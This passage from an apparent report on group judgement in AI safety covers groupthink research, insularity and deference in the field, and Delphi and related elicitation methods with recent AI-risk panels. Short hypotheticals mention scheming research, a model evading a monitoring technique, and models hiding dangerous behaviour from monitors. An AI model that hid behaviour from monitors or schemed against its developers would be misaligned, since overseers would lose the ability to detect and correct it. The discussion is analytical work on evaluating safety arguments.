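In the most ambitious historical study, published in 1992, Philip Tetlock, who also ran the forecasting research described earlier, and colleagues sorted a standard set of statements about group behaviour by how well each fitted historians' accounts of ten decisions. The results matched Janis's verdict on all seven of his original cases, although the historians, like Janis, knew how each decision had turned out. The study traced groupthink to faults in how groups were organised and run, and found little role for cohesion or stress.

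Some separate evidence supports the last step of the theory, that a poor process leads to a poor outcome. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored American decisions in 19 international crises. The more faults they found in the process, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests and the more conflict followed.

### What the experiments support

In a typical experiment, students in small groups spend less than an hour on an invented problem. Researchers vary one or two of Janis's conditions, for example by grouping friends or strangers together or telling the leader to state a preference early. The table compares these results, from Esser's 1998 review, with the historical evidence.

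| Janis's condition | Historical cases | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Did not predict groupthink | Little or no support |
| Isolation from outsiders | Predicted it in McCauley's study | One study, with mixed results |
| Leader promotes an option | Predicted it in McCauley's study | Fairly consistent support |
| Members are alike | Predicted it in McCauley's study | No test reviewed |
| No methodical procedure | Linked to it by Tetlock and colleagues | Some support in three of four studies |
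| Stress | Did not predict it | Poor decisions in one study when cohesion was also high |

Cohesion, which Janis considered essential to groupthink, has the weakest support of the conditions he proposed. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of non-cohesive groups, probably because it is easier to disagree with people one knows. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine studies and found no overall relation between cohesion and decision quality. Their data did suggest that cohesion could harm decisions in large groups held together by personal liking rather than commitment to the task.

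Leaders mattered more. In Matie Flowers's 1977 experiment, groups with directive leaders used less of the available information and proposed fewer solutions. Leana's groups tended to accept the solution a directive leader announced early, though members agreed with it less in private. The voting rule may matter too. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori found that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when they needed only a majority.

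Few of the experiments produced the bad decisions the theory is meant to explain. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies and concluded that researchers had rarely found the full pattern. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions on 64 groups of four. According to Aldag, the data supported two of them, and seven results were significant in the opposite direction. Park's students were playing roles with nothing at stake, whereas Janis was writing about presidents under threat, so the experiment is a weak test of the original theory, but it also gives no reason to apply the theory to ordinary meetings.

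Aldag considers groupthink a good story that people accept because it feels true. One popular use of the word covers any group process that came before a bad decision, which makes it circular to blame the decision on groupthink.

In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron argued that the results are weak because the symptoms, though real, are much more common than Janis thought. Groups show them even without Janis's special conditions, so comparing groups with and without those conditions reveals little difference. In Baron's account, people suppress doubts when they identify with a group, when its opinion on the matter is clear and when they lack confidence in their own judgement, even if there is no crisis and the group is not close-knit.

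The evidence supports several parts of groupthink, but not the idea that they form a single syndrome. The findings on leaders are the most relevant to workshops. In Singapore, the planning committee circulated a draft before participants had recorded their own views, which resembles a leader stating a preference at the start. The participants were mostly not a close-knit group, but this evidence suggests that gives little protection against groupthink.

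### The charge against AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, studied the AI safety field's epistemic culture, meaning the habits by which a community produces and shares knowledge. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community. These groups draw on longtermism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good) and the study of threats to humanity's survival.

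Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, start following the forums, choose a career on the community's advice, and then build models at an AI company while reading safety papers on the same forums. By then the student would have found friends, an employer and reading material through the same community.

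The study shows how views could spread, but does not measure whether anyone held back a doubt or whether the views are wrong. Physicists also share journals, funders and training, and people don't usually doubt their results for that reason alone. How easily outside criticism can get in matters more than these ties, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* has more evidence on this.

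Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Donors close to effective altruism also fund training programmes such as ARENA and MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other effective altruism organisations. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has reported on the field's narrow funding.

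Much of the field's work appears first on the forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

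Transformer does not report what share of the field's money comes from Coefficient Giving, and nobody quoted in the article has measured how often funders reject proposals that challenge their assumptions. Some of the insularity also has ordinary causes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish work, a very long time in this field. Machine learning researchers in general now circulate papers before peer review.

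In a 2025 paper quoted by Transformer, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues also warned of groupthink in research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. They observed that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers, and they compared the work to 1970s studies in which researchers read too much into the signing of apes. They called for more careful evidence but did not dismiss the risk itself.

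### Deference to a few senior figures

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight thought the field was too insular, and four thought its members did not think independently enough. Alex Turner, a researcher, complained of "hero worship" of leading thinkers. Because the interviewer asked people to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others, the interviews can show that experts worry about deference but not how common it is.

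*The problem of graceful deference* (2025), a forum post by TsviBT, describes the writer's own deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and persuaded many of the field's early members to take AI risk seriously. If asked in 2016 why decision theory was worth working on, TsviBT would have given a long argument about the design of artificial agents. TsviBT now thinks a more honest answer would have begun with the fact that Yudkowsky was working on it. In TsviBT's view, such deference led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the public not to build dangerous systems.

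TsviBT accepts some deference, since nobody can become an expert on every question that matters, but thinks people should say when they are deferring. A critic can then examine Yudkowsky's reasons, which is easier than arguing with what "everyone" thinks. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai objected that several of Yudkowsky's strategic choices had looked like obvious mistakes at the time, and that people who planned to spend a career on AI risk could have studied the questions themselves. TsviBT replied that a beginner can't, because each question would take a whole career.

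Newcomers to AI safety match Baron's description of groupthink well. They identify with the field, its leading opinions are clear to them, and they doubt their own judgement. They may repeat a senior researcher's view without feeling any pressure to do so.

TsviBT also thought that the agreement on short timelines, the belief that very powerful AI would arrive within a decade, was less real than it looked. Similarly, the survey by Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers overestimated how many of their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence soon. This resembles the illusion of unanimity on Janis's list, but researchers in natural language processing also misjudged one another's views, so the error is not unique to AI safety. A view that people have copied can also still be correct. The Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026, ten months after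 TsviBT's post, makes short timelines look more reasonable than they did then.

### The field's defence

People in AI safety often disagree in public, which is hard to reconcile with self-censorship. In the 17 interviews, seven people expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard story in which a misaligned AI system takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Krueger thought society could go from nearly normal to having out-of-control superhuman systems in less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, expected the transition to take several months to a couple of years. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said the safety community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world", which a group that took its own morality for granted would be unlikely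 to publish.

The interviewer looked for people with diverse opinions and asked them directly about the field's mistakes, so the project was likely to find disagreement. Everyone interviewed also accepted to some degree that AI might threaten humanity's survival, and their disputes were mostly about how this might happen and what to do about it.

Popular agendas do face opposition, and they can lose support. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out in detail how a model computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributes that enthusiasm partly to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Cotra thought testing models from the outside deserved more of the effort. Google DeepMind, one of the agenda's largest sponsors, has since pulled back from some of its mechanistic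 interpretability work, according to Transformer.

Funders have also offered money for arguments against their own assumptions. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about AI. The fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt before the prizes could be paid. Beckstead pointed entrants to a similar contest that Open Philanthropy held in 2023. One of its two first prizes went to an essay by Quintin Pope, who disputed a well-known argument that human evolution gives us reason to expect AI systems' abilities to suddenly grow faster than their alignment. A forum post by bmg, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, questioned the habit of deferring to Yudkowsky and drew 194 comments.

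Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the ways the community reproduces itself. Prizes can do this even while paying for dissent, because the funder chooses the question and people who reject the whole framework seldom enter. Pope's win shows that the field will reward a strong attack on one of its arguments by someone who knows its literature. It is weaker evidence of how the field would treat a linguist or a labour economist who thought it was asking the wrong question.

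A shared premise may also come from evidence. Krueger says that until recently most academics regarded alignment as a fringe subject. Many have changed their minds as models have improved, including Bengio, who was well known in machine learning long before any public concern about catastrophic risk. People who adopted the premise late and from outside the community cannot have picked it up from the forums when they were young. Some may have followed fashion or money. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe suggested this about academics who took up mechanistic interpretability because students needed supervisors and funders needed people to fund.

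### Pressure or selection?

According to *Making better decisions in groups*, members of a group can lack independence for two reasons. They may already be alike when they join because they have had similar experiences and seen similar evidence, or they may grow alike by influencing one another. Groupthink is an extreme form of this mutual influence.

Suppose 1,000 computer science students read about a research agenda and 200 find it promising. Twenty of the 200 go on to work on it, and an organiser invites 12 of them to a workshop. All 12 agree, honestly and without pressure from anyone, that the agenda is promising, even though four out of five students who read about it did not find it promising.

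The best evidence in AI safety is for this kind of selection. Newcomers arrive through forums, reading groups and training programmes that already treat AI risk as urgent. Alex Altair, who recently hired for a small research team, told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to take on people one already knows. Even the 17 interviews included nobody from MIRI, which many interviewees criticised, because none of the staff the interviewer approached were available.

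The evidence on deference is weaker and comes mostly from personal testimony. Evidence of pressure is weaker still, and the clearest example is of pressure from an employer. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Three interviewees thought that the safety community was too close to the leading companies, and contracts limit what some former staff may say. This is good reason to expect workshop participants to keep quiet about company matters. But Janis was describing people who silence themselves out of loyalty to the group, and researchers who fear their employer's lawyers may still be willing to criticise a colleague's agenda.

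Researchers could test these explanations more directly. MATS received roughly 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier, and it rejects the great majority. A survey could ask all applicants for their views on the main agendas when they apply and again two years later. If successful applicants already held the field's views when they applied, selection would explain much of the agreement. If they moved towards those views and unsuccessful applicants did not, the cause would lie inside the field. Researchers would then have to ask people for their reasons to distinguish those persuaded by the evidence from those following a mentor.

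The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Secret ballots help people who are afraid to speak. People who defer to others might do better if they had to say where they got each opinion. Neither measure helps a panel that lacks people who disagree, and the only remedy is to invite them.

### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Janis recommended that at least one person at every meeting play devil's advocate, arguing against the favoured option whatever their own view. This is convenient for an organiser because it requires no outsiders, and the experiments on hidden profiles showed that it does some good.

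Sincere opponents seem to help groups more than devil's advocates do. In a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, groups that faced a person who really held the minority view produced more and better solutions than groups that faced someone playing the part. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think up more arguments for the view they already held.

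In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members all favoured the same option looked mostly for information that supported it. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this bias less than including someone who actually preferred another option.

Part of the reason may be that people can discount an argument when they know the speaker doesn't believe it. They may also feel that they have now heard the other side, which can happen even when the dissenter is sincere. George Ball, an official in President Johnson's administration, opposed the escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, who served in the same administration, recalled that colleagues encouraged Ball to become the in-house devil's advocate. They heard him out, felt that they had considered the objections and went ahead.

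A workshop on interpretability should therefore invite people who have publicly doubted it, ideally several, since a lone critic is easy to treat as Ball's colleagues treated Ball. Candidates include Hendrycks and the language researchers who complain that newcomers keep rediscovering old methods. The organisers should also let these critics comment on the questions before anyone drafts an answer. Some will decline, as MIRI's staff did, and the organisers can then say in the published summary which views were missing.

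## Does the Delphi method do better than an open meeting?

A workshop can invite sincere critics and still not hear them fairly, because people in a meeting find it hard to ignore who is speaking. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked closely with the Air Force, tried replacing the meeting with a questionnaire. They sent it to experts, told them how the group had answered, and then sent it again. They called this the Delphi method. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial.

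Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Nobody knows whether the right number was near the final range. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that answers drew closer together with each round in most of RAND's experiments. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the Delphi method makes experts more accurate or only makes them agree.

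### Questionnaires instead of a meeting

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, name four defining features of the Delphi method. Panellists are anonymous to one another. They answer in several rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator tells them how the panel as a whole answered. The group's final answer is a statistic, usually the mean or median of the last round, so nobody has to negotiate a wording.

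In the classical Delphi method, each panellist first writes down the issues that seem important, and the facilitator turns the replies into a questionnaire. Panellists answer it with numbers. The facilitator then sends round the median and the quartiles, the two figures that enclose the middle half of the answers. Anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half either defends it or reconsiders, as Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) explains in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

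Suppose seven researchers estimate the chance that a technique for monitoring AI systems will still work on next year's models. They answer 5, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 per cent. The median is 40 and the middle half runs from 20 to 60, so the facilitator asks the people who said 5 and 90 for their reasons. The person who said 5 writes that a model evaded the technique in an unpublished test. In the next round the answers are 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60, and the median falls to 20 because one person shared a fact that the others didn't know.

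Suppose the facilitator had sent round only the median. The next answers might be 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The gap between the highest and lowest would have shrunk from 85 points to 30, much as the students' estimates converged in Zurich, but the median would still be 40 and nobody would have mentioned the failed test.

Rowe and Wright recommend that every panellist give reasons, including those whose answers are near the middle, since people can reach similar numbers for different reasons. They suggest 5 to 20 panellists with different kinds of knowledge and usually three rounds. If panellists disagree for fundamental reasons, Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus.

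### Counting the experiments

In an earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with a simple average of judgments from people who never interacted, or with an ordinary group meeting.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi did better | No clear difference | Delphi did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate individuals | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
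| Ordinary meeting | 5 studies | 2 | 1 |

Delphi did better than averaging in 12 of the 14 studies where one method came out ahead. If Delphi were no better than averaging, a result at least that good would happen by luck only about once in 150 times. But Rowe and Wright's later account of those 12 studies makes the result look less impressive. Only five reported a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may describe the same data. In five more, Delphi did better on most questions or by an amount that could have been chance. In the other two, it helped only under certain conditions. If only the five clear successes are counted against the two failures, luck alone would produce a result at least as good more than a fifth of the time.

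The comparison with meetings rests on fewer studies, and if the two methods were equally good, Delphi would still win at least five out of six about one time in nine. In a further study, by Klaus Brockhoff, Delphi panels did better than meetings on factual questions whose answers could be found in an almanac but worse on forecasts, though the forecasts may have been harder.

There is no consistent evidence that Delphi works better than other structured procedures. One such procedure is the nominal group technique, in which people estimate privately, talk, and estimate privately again. Three studies found no notable difference between it and Delphi, two found the nominal group technique better, and one found Delphi better. The benefit may therefore come mostly from what the two procedures share, such as private estimates before and after people learn what others think. If so, workshop organisers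 could get most of the benefit and still hold a meeting.

Most of these experiments used students, often with simplified feedback, so a panel of experts may do better than these results suggest. In an experiment with professionals by Marvin Jolson and Gerald Rossow, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on questions outside them. It is hard to say which case an AI safety panel resembles, because its members know a great deal about how models work but, as the record of individual forecasts showed, much less about whether a research agenda will prevent a disaster.

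In 1991 Fred Woudenberg reviewed the quantitative uses of Delphi and found no evidence that it was more accurate than other ways of pooling judgements. Rowe and Wright reviewed mostly the same experiments, so they and Woudenberg presumably disagree about how much credit to give partial successes. Delphi probably does somewhat better than an average of individual judgements or an unstructured meeting, but a result isn't necessarily reliable because it came from Delphi.

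### Conformity by post

Woudenberg also concluded that panellists converged mainly because of group pressure. RAND's own Harold Sackman had already made the same charge in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). He argued that the facilitator who sends out the median is in effect telling panellists the "correct" answer, since they know the final median will be the published result. Panellists who hold out also know they may force everyone through another round of the same questions.

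Sackman compared Delphi results with Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s. In a dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. People who watched it alone gave different estimates of how far it moved, but those who heard one another's estimates soon settled on a shared figure, although the light had not moved. Delphi answers also converge within three or four rounds. Dalkey had reported that answers converged as much when participants saw only the group's median as when they also saw reasons, which suggested to Sackman that the arguments contributed little.

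Sackman thought the answers were often worthless from the start. In an earlier Delphi on home information services, panellists' first estimates of the average value of a cashless transaction ranged from one cent to $100. He blamed vague one-sentence questions, which lead each reader to imagine a different future. When he timed himself as a panellist, he answered a 207-question questionnaire in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds per question.

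Sackman was also unimpressed by the experiments that compared Delphi with meetings. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, had picked the leaders of the face-to-face groups at random, and the advantage for Delphi was not statistically significant. In a well-known doctoral experiment of 1966, the meetings had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each question. In a third study, groups that met face to face gave substantially better estimates on a complex software task than Delphi groups did. Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until it had a sound experimental basis.

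The best answer comes from an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996. They asked one group of panellists to answer again, showed a second group the panel's average answers, and showed a third group the other panellists' reasons without any averages. Panellists who saw reasons changed their answers least often, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, and they improved most overall. The other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to make them more accurate.

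Sackman seems to have been right about panels that circulate only statistics, which are the easiest to run. Readers can check for this problem if the organisers publish the first-round answers and the panellists' reasons. Sackman complained in 1974 that most investigators left out the spread of the first round. Häder's *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (1996) still listed inadequate evaluation among the main criticisms of the method, although by one estimate researchers had run about 1,500 Delphi studies by 1979.

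### Two hybrids

Some later procedures, such as the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), bring back the conversation but keep the estimates private. Hemming describes the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. The organiser recruits a diverse group, and each expert looks into the question alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate. A facilitator then shows the experts how their estimates compare and leads a discussion. Afterwards the experts estimate again in private, without having to agree, and the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

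Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in a 2018 study. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which forecast 14 future events and conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Checked against the outcomes, a group's combined judgement was almost always better than those of its individual members, and the second round was better than the first. The discussion also cleared up questions that people had read in different ways, which partly answers Sackman. But Hemming and colleagues compared second estimates with first ones, so their study doesn't show how much better the groups did than an ordinary meeting would have.

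The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which asks experts to reach agreement. A small group of experts receives a dossier of the evidence. Each privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles for the unknown quantity. The facilitator draws everyone's answers as probability curves, and the experts explain why theirs differ. The facilitator then asks them to agree on a single curve for what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This ought to make agreement easier, because an expert can keep a contrary view while accepting that such an observer would take a colleague's doubts seriously.

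The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance covers SHELF, Delphi and Cooke's method, which weights experts by their test scores. There is less evidence for the accuracy of SHELF's curves than for Cooke's weights, because analysts often use SHELF for quantities that nobody will observe for years. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a single group's agreed answer was no better than its members' average, which gives some reason for caution. An organiser who uses SHELF could save the private curves and publish them beside the agreed one.

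### 272 experts on 24 risks

In late 2025 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study on AI risks (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, many times more than Rowe and Wright recommend. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Nearly half of those who named an employer were at universities, and nine people worked for a leading AI company. About four-fifths were in Europe or North America.

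The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Each person rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The three rounds took place in September, October and November, and 214 people finished all of them. Between rounds the researchers sent charts of the panel's answers, the experts' written comments, and AI-generated summaries of the comments. This follows Rowe and Wright's advice to circulate reasons. The researchers also filled in each person's previous answers on the new questionnaire. That saved time, but it made keeping the same answers the easiest choice, which probably made experts less likely to move toward the median.

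For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. Saeri and colleagues asked for these estimates twice, once assuming nobody would introduce new measures against AI risks, and once assuming governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. With no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The table shows four of the risks the panel considered most severe.

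| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" here can mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths about a hundred times worse than the smallest financial loss on the same level of the scale. Two experts could both say 15 per cent, one thinking of a pandemic and the other of a very bad year for cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01 and 0.35 per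 cent, so neither set of figures refutes the other.

The percentages are also means, which hide the kind of disagreement that matters most for rare disasters. The mean is 10 per cent whether ten experts all say 10 per cent or nine say 2 per cent and one says 82 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

The panel may overestimate the risks. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues. Each person also rated the risks in their own speciality, which may be the ones that worry them most. The figures are a careful record of what these specialists believed in late 2025, not measured frequencies, but they are still much more informative than a statement that "experts are concerned".

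All 272 experts answered one question about the whole list, picking the three risks that concerned them most. Of these experts, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If they had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent. The panel did not agree on which AI risk should come first, so its results would not support a workshop's claim of such agreement. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth when the specialists rated severity.

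Sackman's complaint about vague questions also applies to parts of the study by Saeri and colleagues. Experts disagreed about whether a question on the welfare of AI systems concerned harm to the systems or to people, so Saeri and colleagues left the answers out of their main charts. On the risk of unequal performance across groups, a panellist asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. These problems were noticed because the panellists could write comments.

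Some of the panel's other results were firmer. Experts thought that AI users and the wider public were most exposed to the risks, and that the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it were most responsible for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues think the remaining disagreement about exposure is largely about facts and the disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. They conclude that the Delphi method revealed such disagreements but did not resolve them.

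The experts were not asked which safety measures work. The fall in their risk estimates between the two scenarios is a weak substitute, because each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" measures would be, and because a risk that starts at 21 per cent can fall further than one that starts at 10 per cent.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Rowe and Wright advise facilitators to check whether a panellist's probabilities are consistent, and to let the panellist resolve any conflict. They cite an experiment in which most people coped well when an event could either happen or not, but more people gave probabilities that added up to over 100 per cent as the list of mutually exclusive outcomes grew longer. Saeri and colleagues prevented this within each risk by giving people exactly 100 points to share out, but nothing connected an expert's answers on one risk to their answers on the next.

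The panel's figures imply that the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by late 2030 is no lower than 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any single risk. If 18 of the risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If the risks were independent, the panel's real figures would give an even higher chance, because several are well above 10 per cent.

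The risks overlap, however. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The same disaster could also count under competition between developers and governance failure, which are more like causes of disasters than disasters themselves. If the 18 risks were really six independent events, each listed three times and each with a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent.

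Risks can also rise and fall together without overlapping. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of the 18 risks has a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe if progress is fast and a 1 per cent chance if it is slow. Each risk still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now about 57 per cent, because most of the catastrophes would happen together in the fast case.

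The published figures are therefore compatible with a probability anywhere from about one in five to near certainty. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine them, since the joint probability "was not assessed" and the outcomes are probably correlated. They do not explain why they didn't assess it, but the design made it awkward because each of the 24 averages comes from a different set of people, and hardly anyone can have rated all 24 risks.

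The researchers asked all 272 experts about their top three concerns, and could also have asked them all for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any AI-related cause by 2030. An expert who answered 10 per cent after giving 20 per cent to dangerous capabilities alone would then have had an inconsistency to resolve in the next round. The answer would also be the easiest one to check in 2030, because nobody would have to decide which of the 24 risks a disaster fell under.

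### Looking for disagreement on purpose

In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed a version of the Delphi method, called the Policy Delphi, for questions that have no single correct answer. It uses the same tools to bring out the strongest opposing positions and the assumptions behind them, and the facilitator does not try to get participants to agree.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used the Delphi method in 2024 to study how Europe should govern AI. They invited 203 experts, and 29 took part over two rounds, mostly academics, policymakers and think tank staff. Unlike in an ordinary Delphi study, the researchers let new people join in the second round and did not ask anyone to revise an earlier answer. Only 12 people answered both times. This makes the project closer to two linked surveys than to a classical Delphi. Drift towards a median is therefore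 not a concern, but there is also no way to tell whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

The questionnaire's most useful feature was asking separately whether something was desirable and whether it was likely. For example, 86 per cent of respondents called robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, and 28 per cent thought it likely. Asking only whether people supported global governance would have missed this gap. Separating the two questions would also help in judging AI safety approaches, because many researchers might think a method would work if companies used it properly but doubt that companies will.

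Ojanen and colleagues found more agreement than they had expected. The choice of panel may explain some of it, because a Policy Delphi can bring out only the disagreements that its members have. Respondents overwhelmingly rejected relying on industry to regulate itself, but Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that only two people from industry answered the first round and one answered the second.

### Who decides what counts as agreement?

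*Consensus methods for medical and health services research* distinguishes between panellists agreeing with a statement and agreeing with one another, for example by all thinking that the statement is false. Delphi researchers usually measure agreement between panellists, and they have to decide how close the answers must be to count as consensus.

The answers on self-regulation show how much the result depends on this choice. On a five-point scale, 35 per cent of respondents strongly disagreed that the European Union should continue to rely on self-regulation, 45 per cent disagreed, 10 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent agreed. Applying different rules to these answers gives the following results.

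| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ojanen and colleagues: 80% on two neighbouring points of the scale | "High" consensus |
| Middle half of the answers within one point, a common rule in Delphi studies | Consensus |
| Two-thirds on the same side, similar to ANSI's example | Consensus |
| 90% on the same side, similar to Asilomar | No consensus |
| Saeri and colleagues: 90% within one point of the median, and more than 60% on it | No consensus |

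The answers pass the first half of Saeri and colleagues' rule, since exactly 90 per cent lie within one point of the median, but fail the second half because only 45 per cent are on the median. All the rules are defensible, so a newspaper could truthfully report either that the experts had reached a high level of consensus or that they had not.

Rules of this kind can also count uncertainty as agreement. Ojanen and colleagues recorded a "high" consensus on whether governments would severely restrict ever larger AI models within a few years. That consensus combined the 41 per cent who thought this unlikely with the 41 per cent who were neutral.

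Saeri and colleagues give two versions of their consensus rule. In the main account of their methods, more than 60 per cent of the answers must be on the median, but in a supplement on design decisions the figure is more than 50 per cent. A question on which 55 per cent of the experts chose the median would count as a consensus only under the second version. Their data are online, so outsiders can recount the results under both. The rule applies only to the ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible. They were right to use no threshold for the chances of catastrophe, because a panel can have a mean of 10 per cent without any consensus.

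Under this rule, experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings where the median was "extremely vulnerable", the top of the scale, and on 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". They may be surer about the extreme cases. But the scale also stops at five, so everyone who would have gone higher gives the same rating, and this produces some agreement by itself.

An organiser can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the rule before the first round and publishing the full spread of answers. Readers who prefer a stricter rule can then apply it themselves.

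### Rating the argument for an approach

Saeri and colleagues propose a further Delphi on how effective and tractable different safety measures are. Its results would be closer to what a funder needs than a list of risks, but "Is this approach effective?" is the kind of vague question Sackman warned about. The facilitator could instead take the argument that a particular measure makes a particular AI system safe enough to release, split it into claims, and ask panellists to rate each one.

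Suppose the argument for a monitoring system depends on three claims: the monitor can recognise dangerous behaviour, the model cannot hide such behaviour from it, and staff will act on the warnings in time. A panellist who is 90 per cent sure of each claim, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 73 per cent sure of the whole argument. Even if the claims are related, the panellist should be no more than 90 per cent sure. If the panellist has written 95 per cent for the whole argument, the facilitator can point out the inconsistency before the next round.

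The separate ratings would also show where the panel disagrees. Perhaps everyone trusts the monitor and the staff, but estimates of the chance that a model could hide its behaviour run from 10 to 95 per cent. Another round of questionnaires may not narrow that range much, and the organisers shouldn't try to make it. They could ask the panellists with the highest and lowest estimates to design an experiment together, and the other panellists to forecast the result.

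## Would a second panel reach the same conclusion?

A careful Delphi study shows how much its panellists disagree, but other panellists might have given different answers. Putting the same question to a second panel tests this directly. Organisers have tried this in machine learning, medicine and grant funding, and their results give a rough idea of how often a second AI safety workshop would agree with the first.

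### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. The table shows both committees' decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process, as reported in their *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

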